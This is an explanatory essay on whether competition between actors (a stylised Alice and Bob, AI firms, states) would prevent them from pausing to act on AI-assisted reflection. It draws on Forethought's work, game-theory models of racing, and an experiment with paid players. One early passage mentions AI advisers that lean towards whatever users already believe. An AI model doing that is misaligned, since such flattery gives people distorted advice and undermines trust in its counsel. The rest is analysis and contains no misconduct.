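# Competitive pressure as a barrier to acting on AI-assisted reflection

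## What is AI-assisted reflection, and how could competition stop anyone acting on it?

AI-assisted reflection is the use of advanced AI systems to help people work out what future is worth aiming for before they make decisions that are hard to reverse. The hope is that nobody has to know today what the best future looks like. If humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI without a catastrophe, it could then put the hard questions to AI systems that reason about them better than people do, think over the answers, and act.

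Reflection here includes a whole society's thinking as well as one person's. An AI adviser is an AI system that gives accurate, well-reasoned advice and serves the person it advises. The transition is the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work that decides who holds power and resources. People who hold this hope expect most reflection to happen late in the transition or after it, when the advisers are at their best.

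The most ambitious version is the "long reflection", the philosopher William MacAskill's name for a period in which humanity, with the risk of extinction close to zero, delays settling the stars and studies what is valuable. An interview passage in *Quotes about the long reflection* describes perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one proposal for "viatopia", a condition in which society has not yet chosen a long-term goal but is well placed to find and achieve one.

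AI might shorten the time reflection takes. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They expect that each person will be able to run billions of personal reflection processes, each simulating what that person would think after millions of years, from a different starting point. They do not expect everybody's processes to agree.

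### Why good advice might go unused anyway

Competition is only one threat to this hope. The advice itself could also be bad. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe advisers that lean towards whatever the user already believes.

People could also get good advice and not want to follow it. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner may strongly suspect that countless years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money differently, but may still buy the present. Sound arguments also don't always persuade people in the time available. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2,500 BCE.

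Some people will never ask AI to help them reflect. Forethought points out that officials already choose advisers largely for loyalty and personal acquaintance. Procurement or data-privacy rules may also keep the best AI systems out of government offices when important decisions are made.

Any of these could turn out to matter more than competition. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, expect their views to survive it unchanged, or be repelled by the person they would become. Running out of time is a separate failure, and Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, lists it apart from deliberate avoidance. To isolate the effect of competition, we can assume that everyone with power has an accurate and loyal adviser, consults it, and wants to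 act on what it finds.

### The argument from competition

Good advice could still go unused, for the following reason.

1. Good decisions need time, even with good advice.
2. Taking that time costs an actor power relative to rivals who carry on.
3. Some rivals will not take the time.
4. Power gained early decides outcomes that last.
5. So good advice may exist and go unused by those who end up deciding.

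AI could reduce the time needed to make good decisions. If an AI adviser could work through a century of moral argument in an afternoon and explain the result by evening, nobody would lose much by waiting for it. How much people lose by waiting therefore depends on how long reflection takes when AI does most of the thinking. It also depends on whether AI speeds up decisions as much as it speeds up thought, since a week is a long delay if rivals act every hour. Forethought is pessimistic about having enough time: "By default, we simply won't have time for extended deliberation".

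An actor that pauses while its rivals continue loses ground to them. If everybody pauses together, nobody loses ground, so this loss is an obstacle only when somebody might not pause. The economists Fudenberg and Koh begin a paper on this problem with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. One question is why actors who all want time to think might fail to take it. Another is whether AI systems could do the competing while people deliberate, so that an actor might lose very little ground by waiting.

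The rivals in the argument are careless actors, meaning people, companies or states that act without the reflection their decisions deserve, whatever their motives. They include reckless actors, but also a conscientious government that hurries because it fears that others are rushing. Forethought describes both kinds: faster growth rewards those who take shortcuts on safety or ethics, and more scrupulous actors then lower their standards to keep up. A good enough adviser might persuade a careless actor to wait, or might just help that actor move faster, so the premise depends on whether equally good advisers help careless actors as much as careful ones. The outcomes of AI companies' attempts to slow down are evidence on this point.

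Early power matters only if its effects last. Lock-in means that an outcome or set of values has become so entrenched that later reflection cannot change it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that the result is the same if rulers could change course but never will. MacAskill therefore prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which lock-in happens when real uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future is replaced by a much smaller set of likely outcomes.

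A short-lived advantage could grow into lock-in by stages. In MacAskill's illustration, the leaders of a world government are secure for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty. If power can grow this way, the chance to insist on time for reflection may disappear early. People may therefore need to agree on that time before the transition, which raises the question of what such an agreement would require and what they would have to give up for it.

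Even so, lasting power alone does not establish the conclusion. Somebody could race, win, and then consult an adviser for as long as the questions require. Forethought grants that even a world dictator might do this, but considers it less likely because a dictator need never encounter an opposing view. A better reply is that some things are settled during the race, such as who owns what, which promises bind whom, and perhaps what the winner comes to want. The argument is strong for decisions of that kind, but a good deal weaker for decisions that can wait until the race is over.

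### Alice and Bob

Suppose two powers, Alice and Bob, are about equally strong and growing fast. Space has just come within their reach, and they must decide how to settle it and share its resources.

Forethought illustrates the stakes with the resources available in space. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry elsewhere in the Solar System could far outgrow industry on Earth. Probes could also reach some 10 billion galaxies. The minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. Star systems also appear to be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrives first may keep them indefinitely.

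Alice consults her adviser and learns that there are deep questions about what the new places should hold (people, digital minds, or nothing at all), who should own them, and whether the owners may do as they like there. The adviser recommends three years of thought before anyone claims anything, and Alice agrees. Suppose that claiming new resources lets a power double in size every year (an invented figure), and that Bob keeps claiming them while Alice waits. After three years Bob is eight times Alice's size, and her share of their combined holdings has fallen from a half to a ninth.

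Even if Bob is neither greedy nor stupid, has an equally good adviser, and accepts that three years of thought would be best for everyone, he could still launch because he cannot know whether Alice will wait.

In one respect the example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because Alice stops growing while she thinks. If her AI systems could keep claiming resources for her, and leave open what she will do with them, she might lose little by spending the three years thinking.

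### Blockers

MacAskill and Moorhouse call obstacles of this sort "blockers". They ask whether most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to pursue it. A blocker is anything that stops society from reaching those conditions. Extinction is the obvious example, and another is false ideas that spread so well that anyone who encounters them never gets free. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow that there may be blockers nobody has thought of yet. Evolutionary dynamics and early lock-in are the blockers relevant to competition.

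Evolutionary dynamics would mean that humanity never chooses its future. Selection among competitors would explain the outcome better than anyone's deliberation, and this could happen even if nearly everyone held the same moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the idea briefly and cite a longer treatment by Assadi. That paper, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an evolutionary future as one where competition between actors takes the world in a direction that "almost no one would have chosen".

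Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers ate worse and were sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, and the larger farming populations tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, though no one had decided that this should happen.

Competition could again determine the outcome in two ways. Once technology stops changing, the practices that are advantageous then may stay dominant permanently. Or competition may change people's values before they stop and choose. The second possibility is more troubling for anyone who plans to win first and reflect afterwards.

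States today keep many practices that look like competitive handicaps, which seems to count against this argument. Assadi mentions the many countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. The reply is that this freedom may be temporary, because it depends on incomes far above subsistence and on technology changing too fast for selection to catch up with any one set of institutions.

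Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a defensive advantage so great that a community can ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail to appear. Assadi declines to put numbers on this, but if, for example, each condition has a 70% chance of appearing given that the earlier ones have failed, the minimum is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3%. At 50% each, it is 12.5%. A reader who doubts that an evolutionary future is inevitable without these conditions can go lower.

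Good AI advisers would not obviously change competitors' incentives. Assadi notes that choosing the future takes both knowledge and coordination, then sets knowledge aside. AI advisers supply the knowledge and may also help with coordination, but competitors who know that everyone should wait may still be unable to count on each other to do so.

In early lock-in, events close off the good options too soon. By the time the most important decisions come up, the people who face them can no longer bring about a mostly-great future, even if they try. The remedy for evolutionary dynamics can make this problem worse. If star systems are easy to defend, Alice and Bob can ignore each other after settlement and think in peace. But easy defence also makes first claims permanent, so they stand to lose more by pausing before settlement, which is when they need the time to think.

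MacAskill and Moorhouse think widespread agreement on the right values is unlikely even with no blockers, because people who reflect without error may still reach different conclusions or may not care to act on them. They therefore do not conclude that competition is the main problem. They put more hope in trade, in which people who do come to hold the right values bargain with everyone else for much of what they want. The same blockers threaten such trade, as do concentration of power and collective rules that make the best futures unattainable.

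In the summary published by Forethought, MacAskill guesses that the future, given survival, has an expected value of 5 to 10% of what it might be. He doesn't estimate how much of the shortfall is due to competition. The essay is a reason to take the argument from competition seriously, but it is little help in deciding how probable the conclusion is.

It does add that the outcome of any bargain depends on the balance of power between the bargainers and on what would happen if they failed to agree, which makes early losses worse. Alice may still get a deal with Bob when her three years are up, but she will have to negotiate it with only a ninth of the power.

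## Why might actors who all want time to think fail to take it?

Alice lost most of her position during her three years of thought because Bob kept growing. This loss is the private cost of waiting, which is what one actor loses relative to its rivals by pausing while they continue. It depends mainly on how fast the rivals grow.

Suppose two actors start with equal resources, and each normally doubles its resources every D years. If one stops growing for T years while the other continues, the other ends up with 2^(T/D) times as much, so the one that waited holds 1/(1 + 2^(T/D)) of the total. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years. The two faster rates below are invented to show what could happen if AI made growth much faster.

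| Time to double | Share after waiting one year | Share after waiting five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 49% | 46% |
| 1 year | 33% | 3% |
| 3 months | 6% | about one in a million |

Alice's share does not recover when she starts growing again, because Bob is growing just as fast. In absolute terms she has lost only time, and will reach any given size five years later than she would have. That delay is a modest loss if she wants to build cities, but a serious one if she and Bob are going to bargain or fight over something only one of them can have.

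Thinking need not stop all growth, though. If reflection slows Alice's growth by only a tenth, the exponent in the formula shrinks to a tenth. With a doubling every year, five years of slower growth leaves her with 41% instead of 3%. With a doubling every three months, it leaves her with 20%. So how much an actor loses depends on how much of its other work has to stop, as well as on how long the thinking takes.

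One careless actor is enough to put everyone who waits at a disadvantage. Suppose ten actors have equal resources, which double every year. If nine pause their growth for five years and the tenth does not, the tenth ends up with 78% of the total. If resources double only every 20 years, the tenth ends up with 12%, up from 10%.

The formula leaves out some things that would help Alice. Growth may have a ceiling, and if Bob runs out of sites and energy before she returns, she can catch up. If the law protects her property, she can invest in Bob's projects and get richer while she thinks. But if resources belong to whoever claims them first, she is at a disadvantage, since Bob can reach a star before her even when he is growing slowly.

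### What everyone would lose by waiting together

If all actors pause, their shares stay the same, so their only collective loss is from the delay itself. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has guessed that each year of delay would reduce the future's value by about a billionth. A figure of that size makes sense if most of the value lies in resources that will last for billions of years.

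On that guess, a five-year pause by everyone would reduce the total by five billionths. If Alice paused alone for five years while Bob doubled every year, she would lose 94% of her initial share. If her influence is proportional to her share, her private loss from pausing alone is nearly 200 million times the social loss from a pause by everyone.

Christiano's guess is rough and concerns the very long run. Someone who dies during the pause from a disease that faster progress would have cured loses far more than a billionth. But even if the guess were wrong by a factor of a thousand, or even a million, Alice would still lose far more by waiting alone than by waiting together with Bob, so both have something to gain from an agreement.

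### What a head start in space might be worth

Space is the clearest case in which an early start could bring a permanent advantage. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss what the first country to industrialise the solar system would gain. Some gains come from being first to claim scarce resources, such as orbital slots, which a latecomer cannot win back by growing faster. Others would speed up the leader's growth, because an early start gives it better space robots, more chances to test and improve designs, and access to material already in space, which doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

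Parrack and Davidson also discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. With that lead, the United States would lose little by waiting, since it would still be ahead if its own capacity stayed flat while everyone else's combined capacity doubled six times. Waiting would be dangerous for other countries because the United States might use its lead to lock them out of space altogether, a possibility Parrack and Davidson take seriously.

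Rivals could fight back, for example with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites, so a leader tempted to press on also has reasons to bargain. Parrack and Davidson think these advantages could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race ever happens. The losses each side expects from waiting can affect its behaviour long before anyone reaches another star.

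### Rivals who would agree to wait, and rivals who would not

In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. One is the negative-sum race, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. In his example, several parties race to colonise the universe and burn enormous amounts of resources to travel faster, although all of them would prefer to go slower. An agreement to slow down would solve this problem, and every party has a reason to support one because none of them wants the waste. Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make binding commitments easier.

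The other problem is a rival who does not want what waiting would bring. In this case the strategy-stealing assumption fails, meaning that actors with good values cannot always copy the strategies others use to gain influence, and so may fall behind. For instance, a rival that cares only about growing as fast as possible gains nothing from a pause, so Alice has nothing to offer it.

Carlsmith also mentions agents who gain an advantage just by being less reflective or less cautious, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. A reader of the talk applied this to space, where a race to launch probes quickly could put people who want to reflect at a disadvantage. This case is more hopeful than that of a rival devoted to growth, because a good adviser might still persuade Bob to wait.

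To find out which problem she faces, Alice could ask whether Bob would accept a pause if he were certain that she would keep to it. Even if he would, he may still race.

### Two games

The standard way to explain this is the prisoner's dilemma. In the table, each cell gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's.

| | Bob waits | Bob races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alice races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

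If Bob waits, Alice gets 3 by waiting and 4 by racing. If Bob races, she gets 0 by waiting and 2 by racing. She does better by racing whatever he does, and Bob is in the same position. So both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both waited.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use these payoffs to represent the view that countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They think these payoffs are wrong and correct them in stages.

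They begin with the outcome in which both sides race, and lower its payoff from 2 to 1, because racing increases the danger that people lose control of AI systems or misuse them, and gives a country that fears domination a reason to start a preventive war. Some protections also take time regardless of the technology. Legislation, for example, should follow wide public deliberation, but racers keep secret the information the public would need to deliberate. This part of their argument applies almost unchanged to collective reflection.

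Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They question whether the winner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to take control of everyone else, as people who favour racing expect. They doubt that a small lead would be enough, and they think a large one would be hard to keep because rivals could steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres or attack them with missiles.

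Finally, they raise the payoff for waiting together from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers and might make war less likely. This turns the game into a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone.

| | Bob waits | Bob races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice waits** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

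Now both players get their best result by waiting together, and neither gains by racing instead. But if Alice expects Bob to race, she should still race, since 1 is better than 0. With these payoffs, she should wait if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Bob will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, so nobody should rely on the one-in-three figure, but every stag hunt has such a threshold.

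The last correction matters most. After the first two, racing is still never the worse choice for Alice, because she gets 3 either way if Bob waits and does better by racing if he races. Their conclusion that racing is against an actor's own interest therefore depends on how much good cooperation would do, and they do not estimate how likely it is to do enough.

They also take no position on what Alice should do if Bob is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because Alice's own choice affects his. If she races, she convinces him that he must too, but if she holds back, she can still try to deter him or offer him terms. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment, talent moving between leading labs and countries, and the many frontier models that anyone could download. This part of the argument is weaker wherever those conditions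 have changed.

### Which game is reflection?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about safety, where a catastrophe would hurt the winner along with everyone else. A winner whose only mistake was deciding too hastily may be quite comfortable, which makes racing more attractive than it is in their final table.

The share calculation gives a rough idea of which game Alice and Bob would be playing. Suppose each cares only about how well their own share turns out, and that resources committed in haste have only a fraction of the value they would have if used after proper reflection. The table shows Alice's payoff when the pause being considered is five years long, on a scale where 100 means she has all the resources and uses them well.

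| | Doubling every 20 years, haste keeps 80% of the value | Doubling every year, haste keeps 80% | Doubling every year, haste keeps 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Alice races, Bob waits | 43 | 78 | 39 |
| Alice waits, Bob races | 46 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 40 | 40 | 20 |

When growth is slow, Alice should wait whatever Bob does, so they need no agreement. If growth is faster and everything else stays the same, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If haste is also very damaging, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which Alice will wait if she trusts Bob enough.

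If Alice could put off nearly all the important decisions until the race was over, haste might keep 99% of the value. She and Bob would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, but both would race and lose only about 1%. With a doubling every year, the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever haste keeps more than about 52% of the value. So in this simple model, two well-informed actors could lose at most a little under half of the value in a prisoner's dilemma. They could lose more only in a stag hunt, by failing to trust each other.

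Alice's view of waiting depends on the assumptions behind the table. If she also cares about how Bob uses his share, she has more reason to want both of them to wait. If she judges the future by her current values and never learns what she would have thought after reflecting, she will not notice that she lost anything by acting hastily.

### A model of two firms that could stop

In a stag hunt, a lot depends on what each side can see and what it believes about the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study this with a model of two firms developing a dangerous technology. They assume the following:

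- Each firm advances at the same constant speed until it stops, and a firm that has stopped can never start again.
- A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's.
- While either firm continues, a disaster may happen that ends both firms' profits for good. The risk depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

Suppose a firm's rival is frozen at the same level of technology. At every moment, the firm can compare the proportional increase in profit from going a little further with the chance of disaster. It should continue while the proportional increase is greater than the chance of disaster, and stop when the two are equal. The race never goes past that point.

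Suppose both firms have reached the ceiling and each can see immediately when the other stops. If Alice's firm stops, Bob's firm no longer faces an advancing rival, and at this level of risk it would rather stop too. Alice knows this, so she can stop without fear of falling behind. If each firm also knows that the other is rational, no equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm would want to change on its own) goes past the ceiling.

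Competition still does some harm, because the firms always go at least as far as a monopolist would and often go further. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a growing prize. With one choice of parameters, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of time. Two rivals also stop without a treaty, but they may continue until about 3.5, when the risk is nearly twice as high.

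That changes when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. If Alice's firm stops, her profits shrink and the disaster can still happen until Bob's firm notices. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average. Relative to current profits, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever about 1.2, and stopping while the rival never does about 0.7. Racing forever is an equilibrium if firms take more than 15 units of time on average to notice that a rival has stopped.

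Fifteen units is a very long delay when disaster is due in one, so monitoring would have to be poor to cause this problem in the example. With quicker monitoring, every equilibrium ends in finite time. Each firm still prefers to stop second, so each waits for the other and they overshoot the ceiling. When monitoring is fast, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay.

Distrust does more harm. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that will never stop, whatever happens. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, the results depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

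- Below about 9%, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between about 9% and 17%, the firms may both stop at once or race forever, and either outcome is an equilibrium.
- Above about 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely enough to hold out. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the gain from stopping were smaller, the firms would need much more trust.

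Faster monitoring can also make things worse before it makes them better. If news arrives quickly, Alice loses little by carrying on until she confirms that Bob has stopped, and Bob can reason the same way. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, they can stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, waiting for confirmation is too tempting and they race to disaster. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, news travels fast enough for one of them to risk stopping first.

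The model only partly fits a pause for reflection. A firm in the model stops for good, whereas Alice's pause is temporary. She gives up less that way, but Bob can also abandon his pause at any time, a problem Fudenberg and Koh leave for future work. Bob's progress may also be harder to observe. Alice can see whether he is launching probes, but she may not be able to tell whether he is thinking about what to do with the stars or preparing to launch a thousand probes the day the pause ends.

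The disaster is also not always shared. In the model, a leader is willing to stop because pushing too far would destroy its own profits. If Bob's hasty decisions mostly harm other people, or people not yet born, he has much less reason to stop when Alice does.

### More rivals, and reasons to hold back

Fudenberg and Koh's main model has two firms, while Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn's model allows for more than two. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm in the latter model divides its resources between speed and safety, and the first to reach AGI gains an enormous prize. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed.

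Firms may keep racing to AGI even when the expected value of reaching it is negative. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win. Alice could reason the same way about reflection. If someone will settle the stars hastily anyway, she will have to live with the result, and joining in at least gets her some of the stars.

In the model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. A statement of good intentions is usually not enough to make the commitment credible. Limiting firms' resources does not always help. When there are few firms, giving them more resources may improve safety, because they can then invest in both safety and speed.

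Competition can even make actors wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose whether to release an AI system now or later. A firm that waits can test its system privately, but the tests are imperfect. Releasing a system publicly reveals whether it is safe, which also gives the rival evidence about its own, similar system. The first firm to release gains a larger market share.

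The outcome depends on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. When the danger is fairly low, the firms may release earlier than would maximise their joint profits. When it is higher, each may hold back and let the other take the risk of finding out whether the systems are safe. When it is higher still, neither releases early, which is also what they would choose if they cooperated. In some cases a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to, so there are two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both rush. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

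Letting a rival go first makes sense in this model because a firm can withdraw an unsafe system. Some decisions about the future can be reversed too. If Bob tries out a new kind of government in one city, Alice can watch and learn from it without losing anything. But if Bob makes a permanent claim to territory, he will already own it by the time Alice has learned from his mistake.

Bob can also free-ride on Alice's thinking. If she spends three years working out how the stars should be used and publishes her conclusions, he can spend those years claiming stars and then read her work. That gives Alice a reason to keep her conclusions private or to let someone else do the thinking.

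### An experiment with paid players

These models show what rational actors would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online were paired up and each asked to run a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 units, while the opponent earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe they earned 2 each, and if both chose Safe they earned 1 each. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

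Going fast risked a setback that would wipe out a player's earnings from the race. Only the winner, or both players if they tied, could suffer one. The risk rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices a player had made, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The payoffs in this table are calculated from the rules for players who make the same choice every round, over the expected nine rounds. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

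| Maximum risk | Each player's payoff if both always choose Safe | If both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two Unsafe players had a slightly higher expected payoff than two Safe ones, so racing did the pair no harm. At 60% and 90%, the simplified game is a stag hunt, and two Safe players would do far better than two Unsafe ones. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. In every round they could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk, so hidden behaviour does not explain the racing.

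Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk would affect the choice. They found neither effect. Players in the 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than those in the other groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han's other findings come from analyses they had not planned in advance. The clearest is that people responded to what their opponent had just done. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. Part of this difference may arise because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. Their planned analysis allows for this. In that analysis, among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice, which narrowly misses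 the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was significant when the analysis included first-round choices (p = 0.048) but not when it didn't (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with being further ahead associated with more Unsafe play.

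The experiment shows more about how people respond to a racing rival than about how much competition matters overall. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison group without competition. The stakes were a few pounds, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a hasty decision about the long-run future would affect everybody. The players also had no way to make a binding agreement. Some of those who chose Unsafe might have accepted one, and others might have refused because they wanted to win, but their choices in the game don't distinguish the two groups.

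## How long would reflection take if AI did most of the thinking?

Estimates of how long reflection would take range from weeks to a million years. If Alice's adviser could settle everything in a week, waiting would leave her with 49% of her and Bob's combined resources even if Bob's resources doubled every three months. If she needed 25 years, her share would fall to 30% even if his resources doubled only every 20 years.

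### From 10,000 years to a few months

MacAskill's figure of 10,000 years comes from a podcast interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He reasoned that humanity may last for billions of years, which makes 10,000 years almost nothing. This counts only what humanity as a whole loses by waiting. The interview did not cover what any one actor would lose by waiting, because MacAskill was imagining a world that had already made itself safe and in which nobody was settling the stars. In another podcast that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), he suggested that reflection might take a million years.

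By 2026 MacAskill was writing about viatopia instead. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The definition doesn't require such a society to last long. In a footnote, MacAskill says that superintelligence could supply so much thinking that reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time".

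Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, also by MacAskill, estimates that responsible decisions might take thousands of years if decision-makers want to go through the whole process themselves, or only months if they are willing to defer to AI advisers. In a November 2026 essay for Forethought, *How long is the long reflection?*, Stefan Torges gives his impression that people in the field now take seriously the possibility that reflection could take as little as a few weeks.

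The estimates shrank because MacAskill changed his assumption about who would do the thinking. His earlier picture had 10 billion people debating, while in the later one AI systems do most of the thinking and people accept the results. An expectation of greater intelligence doesn't explain the change, because in 2018 he already assumed that the people reflecting would have "vast intelligence" compared with ours.

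According to Torges, the shorter estimates are based on the idea that if AI compresses a century of intellectual progress into a decade, it will compress reflection too. But a tenfold speedup would only shorten 10,000 years of reflection to 1,000. To finish in a month, reflection would have to go 120,000 times as fast. Running more copies of an AI system helps when the work can be divided, but not when each argument is a reply to the one before. AI systems may reach such speeds anyway, but people could not keep up with them. So reflection could be finished in months only if people accepted conclusions they had not worked through.

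People may not agree on which conclusions to accept. Wei Dai, who has written for years about how AI could affect human reasoning, raises this objection in a comment on MacAskill's essay, saying that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thinks this calls for a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, an account of the right way to reason about philosophical questions that is so convincing everyone ends up accepting it. Without that, faster thinking might just give each side more arguments for what it already believes.

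### Learning and becoming

Torges thinks the short estimates conflate learning with becoming. Learning means reaching more accurate beliefs about questions that have right answers, while becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. AI can speed up learning enormously but can do much less for becoming.

AI systems may soon understand the world far better than people do, and people can defer to them instantly. Alice, for example, doesn't need to follow the physics to accept her adviser's estimate of how many stars she can reach. Torges expects this kind of deference to become normal, since most people already rely on experts for most of what they believe. Understanding what the systems have found takes longer, though good explanations would help. Some questions, such as whether we live in a simulation, may stay open however fast AI systems think, because there is little more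 evidence to find.

Becoming is harder to hand over to the adviser. Suppose the adviser scans Alice's brain, runs a huge number of simulations of her reflecting, and reports what it finds. Torges gives several examples of possible results. With more reflection, she would come to value making as much as possible of one particular crystalline structure. With more meditation, she would see the world as perfect and want to change nothing. If she became a more whole person, she would see that her thirst for revenge was getting in the way of a good life.

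Alice now knows where reflection would take her, but she still doesn't care about crystals and still wants revenge, because she hasn't had the experiences that changed the simulated Alices. Torges compares this to what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative choice, where a person can't fully know what an experience is like without having it and being changed by it.

The three results also conflict, and she can't tell from the report which way of reflecting to trust. She could ask the adviser to combine the results, but she would then need to choose a rule for doing so. Torges concludes that becoming takes engagement, experience and practice over a human lifetime, and arguably over several generations. An AI system can encourage, teach and warn her, as a mentor, friend or artist can, but she still has to do the changing.

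This may underestimate how much being told something can change people. In Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings, and he would stop caring about its happiness as soon as he found out. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would give it up if she learned that she only wanted to impress a friend. Alice and Bob's disagreement about digital minds might likewise depend mostly on whether such minds feel anything. How long reflection takes therefore depends on how much disagreement would remain once people agreed on the facts, which nobody has estimated.

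The timescale of a human life also assumes a biological brain. If Alice could move into a computer and live through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, she would have done the reflecting herself. Torges says that whoever comes out of a simulation is someone else. That is convincing if a copy reports back to Alice, but less so if Alice herself is the one simulated, since people also change a great deal over fifty ordinary years.

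### Telling Alice what she will choose

The adviser could also predict what Alice will actually choose, instead of what she would choose after more reflection. Because she hears the prediction before choosing, it has to remain true after she has heard it. Suppose the adviser tells her that she will leave her share of the galaxy empty. Torges works through the possibilities:

- She would have left it empty anyway. The prediction is true, but it hasn't helped her decide.
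- She leaves it empty because of the prediction. The adviser has then made the decision for her without giving her a reason.
- She is so defiant that she does the opposite of whatever she hears. Then the adviser cannot tell her anything true about her choice.
- Several predictions would each come true if she heard them. If the adviser says she will grow generous, she will, and if it says she will grow cynical, she will do that instead. The adviser chooses her future by choosing what to tell her. If she tells it how to choose, she is back to deciding for herself.

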